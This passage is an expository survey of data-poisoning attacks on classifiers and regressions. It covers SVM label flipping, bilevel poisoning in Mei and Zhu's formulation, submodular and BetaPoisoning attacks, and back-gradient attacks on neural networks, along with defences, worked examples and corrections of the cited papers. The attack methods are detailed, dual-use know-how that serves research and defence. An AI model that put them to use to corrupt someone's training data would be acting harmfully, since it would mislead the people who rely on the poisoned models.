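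The RBF figures somewhat exaggerate the danger. The average share of labels that ALFA had to flip rose from 8.0% with 100 training examples to 12.6% with 300, so the smallest training sets were the easiest to attack. The researchers also used the same value of C throughout, and some of the classifiers were poor before the attack. On the covtype data set, for example, flipping 2.2% of the labels was enough, but the RBF SVM was already misclassifying more than a third of the test examples.

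The joint study by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They tuned each SVM by cross-validation and trained it on 500 examples from each of five data sets. They tested improved versions of both earlier attacks along with two new ones. One new attack treats labels as continuous numbers. The attacker differentiates the KKT conditions with respect to the labels, much as in the gradient attack, and then rounds the result. The other starts with single label flips and gradually builds larger groups that do more damage together.

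With 20% of the labels flipped, all four attacks raised the error to nearly 50% in most cases, while the simple strategies barely raised it to 30%. Building up groups of flips was often the most damaging method, but it took much longer to compute. The study assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set, and did not determine how well the attacks would work with less information.

The results also qualify the common advice, based on earlier theory, to use bounded kernels such as the RBF kernel because they limit the influence of any one training point. That helps against an attacker who can move a point far away, but a label-flipper leaves the points where they are, and the RBF kernel's flexibility makes it easier to bend the boundary around the false labels.

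Random errors are much less harmful. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that an SVM's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. That could not happen with random flips in a two-class problem, because most of the labels would then be wrong. It is possible with many classes, because the false labels may be divided among so many classes that the true label is still the most common.

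### When the best flips are easy to find

The search is hard because every flip changes the multipliers of other points. If C is very small, however, every multiplier stays at its maximum whatever the labels are, so an input's score is simply a sum of contributions from the training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses this case to calculate exactly how many flips it takes to change one prediction.

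Suppose five training examples contribute 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1 to a positive score, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the largest one reduces the total only to 0, and flipping the next reduces it to −6, which changes the prediction, so the attacker needs at least two flips. In general, flipping the labels with the largest contributions first changes the prediction with the fewest flips. This minimum gives the defender a guarantee for each input, but only for an SVM with a very small C. It does not show which flips cause the most errors overall, which is a harder problem.

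### Correcting the kernel

In their 2011 paper, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also proposed a defence that changes the kernel values used in training. Suppose each label is flipped independently with probability μ. The training problem contains the labels only as products of pairs, yᵢyⱼ. Such a product keeps its sign if both labels or neither are flipped, so its expected value is (1 − 2μ)² times the true product. The defence multiplies the kernel value of every pair of different points by this factor, but leaves the value of each point with itself unchanged, because a label multiplied by itself is always 1.

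If μ is 10%, the factor is 0.64. Similarities between different points then count less, while a large multiplier on any single point is penalized as much as before. Training therefore tends to spread the weight over more points, so one false label has less influence. The correction adds almost no computation to training and keeps the problem convex, but the defender has to guess μ.

The corrected SVM is vulnerable to ALFA because it assumes that label flips are independent, while ALFA chooses them for their combined effect. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to the corrected SVM and found that the SVM withstood random label noise, but that the attack still greatly degraded its performance.

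*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents a more recent defence, which simulates an attacker during training. In each round, the attacker finds the points with the largest multipliers and flips the labels of a random selection of them, and the SVM then takes one training step on the altered data. The 2011 attack instead favoured reserve points, whose multipliers are zero. Bal and colleagues therefore also tested their defence on attacks that it had not trained against, including ALFA and the revised version of the 2011 attack.

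## Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

Each attack so far came with its own calculation, written for one kind of learner. Mei and Zhu put such attacks into a common form, in which the attacker states what kind of model would be useful and what each change to the data would cost. The victim's own training procedure supplies the rest:

minimise over D:  R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀)

where θ_D is the θ that minimises O(D, θ)

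D₀ is the clean training data, D the altered version, and θ_D the model that training produces from D. O is the learner's objective, usually a loss plus a penalty. The attacker risk R measures how far θ_D is from what the attacker wants, and the attacker effort E measures how much D differs from D₀. The attacker may also be limited to certain data sets, such as those that differ from D₀ in at most ten examples. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because the outer problem, choosing the data, contains an inner one, fitting the model.

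Suppose a learner estimates a single number θ from four measurements that add up to 10. It minimises ½Σ(yᵢ − θ)² + ½θ², which gives θ = Σyᵢ/5 = 2. The attacker wants an estimate of 3, so R is ½(θ − 3)², and E is 0.02 times the sum of the squared changes. The best attack adds 1 to every measurement, which raises the estimate to 2.8 and makes R + E = 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. Adding 1.25 to every measurement would raise the estimate to exactly 3, but R + E would then be 0.125.

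The SVM attack by Biggio and colleagues is a special case of the general form. Each permitted data set consists of D₀ plus one point with a fixed label. The attacker's risk is the negative of the hinge loss on the validation set, so minimising the risk maximises the loss. The effort term is zero, so only the bounds on the point's features limit how far the attacker can move it. The general form also allows the attacker to optimise many points together.

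### Machine teaching

Mei and Zhu borrowed the two-level form from machine teaching, which Zhu had been studying as a way to design lessons for human students. Machine teaching reverses the usual machine learning task of finding a model from given data. It starts with a given model and looks for training data that will lead a learner to it.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of choosing examples for a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, where the correct label changes from negative to positive. With randomly chosen examples, the learner needs about 1,000 to get within 0.001 of the threshold. If it can choose which points are labelled, it needs about ten, because each label halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to provide only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

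A teacher and a poisoner may both know the model they want a learner to reach, but have to produce it through training examples. A geologist can't copy a rule for classifying rocks into a student's head, and a spammer can't write new weights into someone else's filter. The main mathematical difference is the penalty term, which in teaching usually penalises the number of examples and in poisoning penalises changes to an existing training set.

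The right examples depend on the learning algorithm. Suppose the goal is to teach the line y = 2x to a learner that fits a slope θ through the origin. One example at x = 1 and y = 2 is enough for ordinary least squares. Ridge regression, which minimises (y − θx)² + λθ², would learn a slope of only 2/(1 + λ) from that example. If λ is 1, the teacher has to change the example's y to 4, a false value, for ridge regression to learn the correct slope of 2.

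### Replacing the inner problem with equations

To evaluate the risk of a data set, the attacker must work out what model it would produce. Bilevel problems like this one are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Mei and Zhu therefore require the learner's objective to be convex and regular enough for the KKT conditions to identify its minimum, and the attacker's changes to be continuous. For example, an attacker can alter the features of an email or the response in a regression, but can't flip labels.

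The KKT conditions then replace the inner minimisation of O, leaving a single problem with equations and inequalities as constraints. If the learner has no constraints of its own, the only condition is that the derivative of O with respect to θ is zero. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) cites a result by Dempe and Dutta that the replacement keeps the same global solutions if the inner problem is convex and if, for every data set the attacker may choose, some candidate solution strictly satisfies all the inner inequalities.

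Let f(D, θ) = 0 stand for the equations among these conditions. When the data change slightly, the model must change in such a way that f stays at zero. With θ′ for the rate at which the model changes with the data, this means

(∂f/∂θ) θ′ + ∂f/∂D = 0,  so  θ′ = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂D)

The implicit function theorem guarantees that this works if f is smooth and the matrix ∂f/∂θ has an inverse. The attacker never needs a formula for the trained model itself. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's objective is

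(∂R/∂θ) θ′ + ∂E/∂D

In the example with four measurements, f is 5θ − Σyᵢ. Its derivative is 5 with respect to θ and −1 with respect to each measurement, so θ′ is 1/5. Before the attack, ∂R/∂θ is 2 − 3 = −1 and the gradient of the effort is still zero. The derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to each measurement is therefore −1 × 1/5 = −0.2, so raising a measurement lowers the objective.

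The attack repeats the following steps:

1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient of risk plus effort.
3. Move the data a short distance against the gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the permitted set, replace it with the nearest data set inside.

Mei and Zhu's printed update adds the gradient instead of subtracting it. In the example, that would lower the measurements and push the estimate away from 3. The plus sign must be a mistake, because they state the problem as a minimisation and describe the method as gradient descent.

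The attacker's problem can be non-convex even when the learner's is convex, so the descent may stop at a local minimum. Mei and Zhu refer to "optimal" attacks, but they are more careful in a companion paper, *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2015), which applies the same method to a program for finding topics in document collections. There they describe their solution as efficient "up to local optima".

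### The derivative for logistic regression

Logistic regression computes a score hᵢ = w·xᵢ + b, like a linear SVM, and turns it into a probability with the function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). Let pᵢ = 1 − σ(yᵢhᵢ) be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for example i. Training minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢhᵢ)) + ½μ‖w‖²

and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

μw = Σ pᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

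Every example therefore pulls the weights in its own direction, and the examples that the model fits worst pull hardest. If the attacker moves example i by a small vector v, the weights change by

H⁻¹ [pᵢ yᵢ v − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(w·v) xᵢ]

where H = μI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ. The first term in the brackets is the change in the direction of the example's pull. The second is the change in its strength, since the move also makes the example easier or harder for the model to fit. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for the adjustment of all the other examples. H always has an inverse because μ is positive.

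Mei and Zhu use half the squared distance between the learned and target weights as the risk, and λ/2 times the sum of squared feature changes as the effort. The effort therefore adds λ times the change already made to each feature to the gradient, which pulls the data back towards their original values. The printed formulas need two corrections. The formula for H contains λ where it should have the learner's μ, and the derivation leaves out the constant b, which also changes when the model retrains.

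### The derivative for the SVM

The trained weights of a linear SVM are w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the multipliers αᵢ lie between 0 and C. Mei and Zhu differentiate this formula with the multipliers held fixed. Moving a training point xᵢ by v then changes the weights by αᵢyᵢv, which is zero unless the point is a support vector.

But the multipliers depend on the data, as Mei and Zhu note, and the gradient that Biggio and colleagues derived three years earlier accounts for how the multipliers change as the attack point moves. Ignoring this change matters even in the earlier four-point example, where the attack point at (0.5, q) has a multiplier of 1 and a negative label, and the SVM's weights are (1, −q). If the point moves up slightly, the second weight falls by one unit for each unit of distance, as the simplified derivative predicts. If the point moves slightly to the right, the simplified derivative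 predicts that the first weight will fall at the same rate, but that weight stays at 1 because the multipliers of the two margin points change to offset the move.

The simplified derivative is exact if all the support vectors are error points, because their multipliers then stay at C. Otherwise it may send the attack in a poor direction, so the resulting attack may not be the best one. This does not undermine the measured risk, because the method retrains the SVM after every step.

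The same simplification affects Mei and Zhu's claim that the SVM attack is a convex problem, for which they cite their technical report of November 2014. If the multipliers and the set of support vectors are fixed, the weights are a linear function of the features, and the sum of risk and effort is convex. A small counterexample shows that the sum need not be convex when the multipliers can change with the features.

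An SVM trained with C = 10 on one negative example at −a and one positive example at a learns a weight of 1/a for the values of a used here. Suppose the target weight is 2, the original value of a is 2, and λ is 0.1, as in Mei and Zhu's SVM experiment. Risk plus effort is then 0.600 at a = 1, 0.914 at a = 1.5 and 1.125 at a = 2. If the problem were convex, the middle value could not exceed the average of the other two, which is 0.863. The attacker's problem is therefore not convex in general, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

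### Wine and spam

Mei and Zhu tested the method on two public data sets, with invented goals for the attacker.

| | Wine quality | Spambase |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,600 wines with 11 features | 4,601 emails with 57 features |
| Learner | linear SVM, C = 1 | logistic regression, C = 0.01 |
| Attacker's goal | only alcohol seems to matter | the filter ignores the word "credit" |
| Effort of the computed attack | 370 | 232 |
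| Effort of a simpler attack | 515 | 390 |

The wine data contain a quality score for each wine, which the researchers converted into a label of good or poor. To obtain target weights, they relabelled the wines according to whether their alcohol content was above average and trained an SVM on those labels. The attack changed the wines' features, but not their quality labels, so that an SVM trained to predict quality would have weights closer to the target. It mostly changed the alcohol values, so that alcohol appeared to correlate strongly with quality. The simpler attack moved each wine separately to the nearest point where the target SVM would give it no hinge loss.

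For the spam filter, the target weights came from training on a copy of the data in which "credit" never occurred. The simpler attack used that copy as the poisoned data set. The computed attack reached the same weights with 41% less effort by lowering the frequency of "credit" in spam and raising it in legitimate mail. It took less effort because both changes reduce a positive weight on "credit". In the equation for the trained weights, each email's contribution to that weight is proportional to the word's frequency and has the sign of the email's label.

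In both experiments, the attack reduced the risk to about zero. But Mei and Zhu do not report test error, and the change in a model's weights is a poor guide to it. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier along with its constant changes the weights a lot without changing any predicted labels. A much smaller change in one weight may change many labels if the feature varies a lot. The results show that an attacker can move a model's weights to chosen values, but they can't be compared with the rise in test error that Biggio and colleagues measured on digits.

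The comparisons also give little evidence of how close the attacks came to the best possible ones, since the simpler attacks barely use the structure of the problem. The set-up places no bounds on the features, so a computed email could contain the word "credit" a negative number of times, which no attacker could write.

An attacker can first choose a target model that makes many errors, then poison the training data to steer the classifier towards it. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) does this with target classifiers of given error rates and reports the test accuracy of the resulting SVMs. Its attack adds poison points one at a time and does not need their number to be fixed in advance. The paper also computes a lower bound on the number of poison points any attack would need to produce a given model, which helps readers judge how much the attack could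 still be improved.

### Hiding a warming trend

The third experiment is a regression whose solution can be worked out by hand. The 101 data points are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. The least-squares line falls by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants a slope of zero or more and can change the number of frozen days in any year.

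The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the yearly values. The weight of year x is

(x − 1950) / 85,850

where 1950 is the average year and 85,850 is the sum of the squared distances from it. One extra frozen day in 2000 therefore raises the slope by 50/85,850, or about 0.0006. An extra day in 1960 raises it by a fifth as much, and one in 1950 has no effect. The attacker needs changes that raise the slope by 0.1 in total.

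If the effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attacker should spread them out. The second day added to a year takes three times as much effort as the first, since the square rises from 1 to 4, so it soon takes less effort to change another year. At the optimum, a little more effort changes the slope by the same amount whichever year it is spent on, which happens when each change is proportional to the year's weight. The attacker therefore adds 0.1 × (x − 1950) days to year x. This takes 5 days away from 1900, adds 5 to 2000 and leaves 1950 unchanged, which makes the fitted line flat.

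If the effort is the sum of the absolute changes, each added day increases it by the same amount, however many days the attacker has already added to that year. The attacker should then make all the changes at one end of the series, where a day has the most effect on the slope. Adding 0.1 × 85,850/50, or about 172, days to the year 2000 raises the slope by the required amount.

| | Squared effort | Absolute effort |
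|---|---|---|
| Years changed | 100 | 1 |
| Largest change | 5 days | 172 days |
| Sum of absolute changes | 255 days | 172 days |
| Sum of squared changes | about 860 | about 29,500 |

Mei and Zhu's solution changes the figure for the last year. Subtracting 172 days from the 1900 figure would flatten the line equally well, but it could make the number of frozen days negative.

Each attack is exactly optimal for its own measure of effort, but the two would look very different to someone checking the data. Changes of up to 5 days might pass for ordinary variation between winters, but nearly half a year of extra ice would stand out on any plot. The effort function is a stand-in for the risk of detection, so a poor choice can make the optimal attack easy to catch.

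*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses a similar attack as a test problem. The attacker can change the responses of 100 training examples within a fixed budget and tries to maximise the model's error on validation data. The poison remained effective on separate test data.

### The cost of finding a good attack

The matrix ∂f/∂θ has a row and a column for every parameter of the model, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Inverting it is trivial for the spam filter, which has 57 weights, but would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations at every step for a neural network with a million parameters. The attacker can solve one system of linear equations per step instead of computing the full inverse, but that system is just as large.

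Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) raised a further objection in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. The derivative is correct only at an exact minimum of the learner's objective, so the attacker has to retrain the model fully at every step. People who train neural networks often stop well before reaching one. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore developed a different way of computing the gradient.

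Finding the best attack and proving it optimal remains very hard, even for small linear models. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) gave the commercial solver Gurobi an exact version of the problem with both numerical and categorical features. Gurobi found the optimum only for a toy case with one poison example and at most two features of each kind. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applied global optimisation to logistic regression, which Mei and Zhu had attacked by descent. Its reformulation substantially tightened the proven limits on what an attack could achieve, but the paper reports that certifying an optimum is still difficult.

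This matters more to defenders, who need to know the worst case, than to attackers, who only need an attack that does enough damage.

### What the attacker has to know

The ridge regression example shows how a teacher can miss the intended slope without the full knowledge that Mei and Zhu assume. A teacher who believes that λ is 1 shows the learner the value 4 to teach a slope of 2. If λ is really 3, the learner learns a slope of 1.

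Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who is unsure of λ can't teach an exact slope with any finite training set. But the teacher may be able to improve the estimate of λ by presenting a few examples and asking the student for a prediction. A teacher who knows nothing about the student's algorithm can still try out data sets and observe the resulting models, though this is slow for a poisoner.

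The transfer attacks that Demontis and colleagues tested only partly remove this difficulty, because they aim to raise the model's error, and many different changes to the model will do that. An attacker who wants the model to have particular weights has much less room for mistakes.

### Discrete changes

Gradient descent can't be used when the attacker must choose between two labels or pick from a fixed set of documents. In a follow-up, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) studied attacks of this kind that have a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. Adding an item to a large collection never helps more than adding it to a smaller part of that collection. For these attacks, a greedy method that repeatedly takes the item with the largest gain for the effort required does reasonably well.

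In the first attack, the attacker flips labels to move a classifier towards a target model. Each flip has a cost, and its gain is the amount by which it lowers the target model's loss. For instance, a flip that lowers an example's hinge loss from 3 to 0 has a gain of 3. The gains add up, so the attacker faces a knapsack problem, which is to choose the flips with the largest total gain whose total cost stays within a budget.

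This is much easier than the original problem because the attacker doesn't have to predict the result of training. The flips make the labels agree with the target model, but they don't guarantee that training will produce that model. Mei and Zhu call the loss "merely an encouragement" towards the target model.

They state that the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible total gain, but the procedure as they describe it does not always do so. Suppose the budget is 100, and the attacker can choose between a flip with a gain of 2 that costs 1 and a flip with a gain of 100 that costs 100. The greedy method takes the first because it offers more gain per unit of cost, which leaves too little of the budget for the second. Comparing the final result with the best single flip, and keeping the better of the two, fixes this. The flaw hardly matters in their experiment,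 where every flip costs between 1 and 10 and the budget is 700.

That experiment used records of 699 breast tumours, each labelled benign or malignant. The attack aimed to reverse the sign of one feature's weight, so that a doctor reading the weights would draw the wrong conclusion about that feature. For both logistic regression and the SVM, the greedy attack approached the target weight much faster than random flips. The other weights kept their signs and changed by at most 0.2. Mei and Zhu wrote that they knew of no earlier label-flipping attacks, although their reference list includes the 2012 paper on ALFA. They compared their attack only with random flips, so the experiment does not show whether the attack improves on ALFA.

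The second attack adds positive-labelled examples from a fixed pool to the training data of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Around each added example is a region where inputs previously classified as negative are now classified as positive. The total damage is the share of inputs that fall into at least one of these regions. Because the regions can overlap, adding more examples has diminishing returns.

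Here Mei and Zhu measured the effect on predictions. On the digits 1 and 7, adding 40 images, less than 1% of the training data, changed the predicted label of roughly 4% of the validation images. All 40 were 7s labelled as 1s, spread loosely over the whole class, because a mislabelled 7 affects few other images in a sparse area and has less influence among many correctly labelled 7s. On hotel reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable, 40 additions made up about 2% of the training data and changed roughly 14% of the predicted labels.

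Attacks that combine discrete and continuous changes remain difficult. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* alternates between the two, adjusting the numerical features by local optimisation and then switching categories in whichever direction harms the model most. On small data sets, this did more damage than changing the numerical features alone.

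### Whether linear classifiers need any of this

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether an attacker who only wants to raise the error of a linear classifier has to solve a two-level problem. Their alternative, BetaPoisoning, does not use the classifier. It places each poison point where examples of one class are most densely packed and labels it as another class.

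To find such a place, the attacker takes a validation set and scores each candidate point x by its average similarity to the examples xₖ of the chosen class:

P(x) = average of exp(−‖x − xₖ‖² / h)

The constant h is the average distance between two examples of the class. The attacker builds each poison image as a weighted mixture of a few randomly chosen real images and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent. On MNIST, 15 real images were enough, so the attacker had to optimise 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the attacker optimised 30 weights instead of 3,072 pixel values. The attack needs neither the victim's training set nor any retraining.

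Cinà and colleagues compared BetaPoisoning with gradient attacks that do solve the two-level problem: the 2012 attack on the SVM and a version for logistic regression. They trained on 400 MNIST images or 300 CIFAR-10 images and measured how long each method took to create enough poison to make up 20% of the enlarged training set. With C = 1, the average times for one pair of classes from each collection were:

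| Classifier and data | Gradient attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 seconds | 9 seconds |

The last gradient attack took almost five hours. Despite the difference in time, BetaPoisoning lowered test accuracy by about as much as the gradient attacks, and sometimes by more when regularisation was weak. It also worked on sets of three digits, where the 2012 attack can't be used.

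The result is surprising because the dense centre of a class is a poor place for a single poison point. Cinà and colleagues mapped the validation loss for every position on artificial data and found the best position far from where their own method puts the point. In the nearest-mean example at the start, a false label on a typical point also did almost no harm. But BetaPoisoning adds many points in the same area. On the digits, 100 poison images with the wrong label lie among about 200 clean images of the attacked class, and no straight boundary can fit both groups.

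So the finding applies best to an attacker who can contribute a large share of the data. When only one or a few points are available, their exact position matters more, so optimising it is more worthwhile. The comparison was also with gradient methods, which may stop at local maxima rather than reach the true optimum of the two-level problem. And BetaPoisoning can only cause errors. It doesn't help an attacker who wants to hide a warming trend or make a filter ignore one word, because those goals require predicting how the altered data will change the learned model.

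If the aim is only to degrade a linear classifier, though, the evidence favours the method that needs less computation, and later work has treated that method as a threat in its own right. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) says such heuristics are appealing because the two-level problem takes so much computation to solve.

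## How much damage the attacks do on full-size data and neural networks

Many of the error figures so far come from classifiers trained on a few hundred examples or fewer, such as the SVM that Biggio and colleagues trained on 100 images of digits. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues criticised early tests on linear classifiers for using very small data sets and for not comparing new attacks with existing ones. They cited the 2011 work on label noise and Mei and Zhu's attacks, among others, but the criticism about size applies at least as well to the 2012 digit experiment.

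Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran the 2012 SVM attack and a later gradient attack on the digits 1 and 7, always adding attack images equal to 3% of the clean set. Both attacks did less damage as the training set grew, even though the attacker's share of the data stayed the same, probably because additional clean images limit how far the boundary can turn.

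### Four attacks on linear classifiers

Suya and colleagues tested four of the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, with no defences in place. The influence attack follows a gradient, much like the 2012 attack. The min-max attack looks for points that keep the training loss high for any model the learner chooses. The KKT attack starts from a bad target model and computes points that would make training produce it. The fourth is the model-targeted attack that adds its points one at a time. All but the influence attack need a target model, so the researchers flipped labels to create targets with error rates from 5% to 70%, and kept the best result.

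The attackers added points equal in number to 3% of the clean set. For digits, pixel brightness had to stay between 0 and 1. For the Enron emails and Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images, each feature had to stay between its lowest and highest values in the clean data. The attackers knew both the training data and the clean test data.

The table gives the best result against the linear SVM. Its last two columns belong to the explanation that follows.

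| Data set | Error before the attack | Added error, in percentage points | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ range open to attack points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
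| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron spam, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one data set, so the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of attack. The Dogfish figure, which the paper's text rounds up to about 9, should be read with caution because the attack fitted itself to the few hundred test images. The error reached 31.8% on those images but only 6.5% on the training images, so Suya and colleagues took both sets into account.

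They call an attack effective if it raises the error rate by more percentage points than the percentage of poisoned data it adds. An attack that adds 3% extra data must therefore cause more than three extra mistakes per hundred inputs. By this standard, the attacks failed on two of the digit pairs, but on Enron they exceeded the threshold by a factor of ten. The 2012 attack image, which made up about 1% of its small training set, easily met the standard. The attacks on Adult narrowly met it by adding 3.2 points of error, although Suya and colleagues count Adult among the robust data sets.

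This measure doesn't account for the classifier's error rate before the attack. On the digits 6 and 9, the error rose from 0.3% to 3.0%, a tenfold increase, yet the attack still counts as ineffective. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of the error after the attack to the error before it might matter more where security is critical.

### Why some data are easier to poison

The digits might be hard to poison, or the attacks might be too weak. To find out which, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack in a very simple case. Each example is a single number, and the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. The SVM's weight can only be 1 or −1, so training determines where the boundary goes and which side counts as positive. Attack points must lie between −u and u.

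They proved that the attacker needs to place points only at the two extremes, labeled positive at −u and negative at u. If the attack points have enough total loss, training swaps the two sides, and the classifier gets nearly everything wrong that it used to get right. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the boundary.

The class means and variance from the nearest-mean example, −1.5, 1.5 and 0.6, show how different these outcomes are. With attack points equal to 3% of the clean data, the boundary shifts by at most 0.07 and the error rises from 2.64% to 2.69%. To swap the sides, the attacker has to make the correct classifier look worse than the reversed one. The average hinge loss on clean data is 0.12 for the correct classifier and 2.50 for the reversed one, a difference of 2.38. If the attacker divides the points equally between the two extremes, each has a loss of 1 + u under the correct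 classifier and none under the reversed one. The swap therefore requires

0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 2.38

or a u of about 78. At that distance the error jumps to 97.4%. If the class means were −5 and 5, the attacker would need a u of about 199.

In a real SVM the weight can take any value, so the change is less abrupt. A distant attack point has such a large loss that training shrinks the weight to reduce that loss. The scores of the two clean classes then move closer together, and a small shift of the boundary causes many errors. In simulations with an unrestricted weight, Suya and colleagues found that the damage grew steadily with u once u was large enough. They also found more damage when the classes overlapped more.

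A linear classifier with many features also reduces each example to one number, w·x, so the same quantities apply along the direction of the clean model's weights. Suya and colleagues measured the distance between the class averages in that direction, the spread within the classes, and the length of the interval that attack points can reach. In the Enron data, the class averages are close together relative to the spread, and the interval is about a hundred times as long as the distance between the averages.

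These quantities limit the damage because training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The poisoned model's total loss therefore cannot exceed the clean model's on the same data. The clean model's loss is small if the clean classes are well separated and no permitted attack point can lie far on the wrong side of the boundary. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a small total loss leaves room for few errors. The limit is loose, however. For the digits 1 and 7, the researchers' best version of it, which is approximate, allows an error of 20.1%, while the best attack reached 3.6%. A stronger attack on these digits may still exist.

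The comparison across seven data sets shows only a correlation, but one experiment comes closer to showing a cause. Suya and colleagues allowed a pixel brightness of up to 10 in the attack images of the digits 1 and 7 and left the clean images unchanged. The added error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. Nothing else in the set-up changed, though no real image has pixels that bright.

The error before the attack is a poor predictor of how much the attack will add. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary gave a nearly perfect classifier that was just as easy to poison. Adult has a high initial error, but the attack added little to it. Adult's ratio of separation to spread is so high partly because the researchers counted only the test examples that the clean model classified correctly. With all the test examples included, the ratio falls from 9.65 to 1.45, not far above Enron's 1.15.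 They argue that the ratio for correctly classified examples is more relevant to new errors, since an attack cannot spoil a prediction that was already wrong.

### Working backwards through training

The gradient attacks on SVMs and logistic regression rely on equations that identify the trained model exactly. Neural networks have no such equations. Their loss has many minima and other flat places, so a gradient of zero does not determine which model training will produce, and two runs from different starting weights usually end in different models. People also often stop training early, before the gradient reaches zero.

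*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* treats the model as the result of a fixed number of training steps instead of an exact minimum. Suppose the earlier learner, which estimated θ from four measurements adding up to 10, uses gradient descent and subtracts 0.1 × (5θ − 10) from θ at every step. Starting from 0, θ becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the exact answer of 2.

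If the victim stops after three steps, the attacker needs to know how a change in one measurement affects the value 1.75. The last step passes on 0.1 of the change. The second step also passes on 0.1, but the last step halves it to 0.05. The first step's 0.1 is halved twice, to 0.025. The total is 0.175. The formula for the exact solution gives 0.2, which is slightly too high for this victim.

For a network, this calculation uses the weights at every step, and storing them all would take too much memory. Back-gradient optimisation keeps only the final weights and recovers the earlier ones by running training in reverse. The printed procedure recovers them only approximately, because it undoes each step with the gradient at the later weights. In the example, it would go back from 1.75 to 1.625 instead of 1.5. Smaller training steps reduce the discrepancy.

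Muñoz-González and colleagues first tried the method on spam and ransomware detection with 100 training examples. When the attacker controlled 15% of the spam training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. In a test with all ten MNIST digits, adding 60 attack images to 1,000 clean training images nearly doubled the error of logistic regression.

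Then they attacked a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 weights. They added 10 attack images to 1,000 clean images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The network's error hardly changed, while the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. The researchers called this a proof of concept and left a systematic test for later. They had shown that an attacker could compute attack images for a deep network, but not that the images would do much damage.

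### Neural networks trained on all of MNIST

In 2022, Lu, Kamath and Yu compared attacks on the complete MNIST and CIFAR-10 data sets, with attack images equal to 3% of the training set. They complained that existing studies differed in their assumptions about the attacker and often used only part of a data set, which hid how long an attack on the full set would take.

Their own attack alternates between one step by the poisoner and 20 training steps by the victim on the new data. The poisoner changes the data in the direction that raises the validation loss, accounting for the effect on the victim's weights. The attack estimates that effect with a formula that assumes the network has reached an exact solution, although it has not. It solves the resulting linear equations approximately, without storing their full matrix.

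The attack also creates its images in batches, using a second neural network that turns clean images into poisoned ones. The attacker adjusts that network's weights instead of every pixel. Before the attack starts, the network learns to reproduce its input so that its output will resemble real images. The poisoned images keep their original labels. The running time does not grow with the number of attack images, whereas older methods had to compute them one by one.

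The table shows how far test accuracy fell on MNIST, in percentage points, and how long the computation took.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | Back-gradient attack | 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

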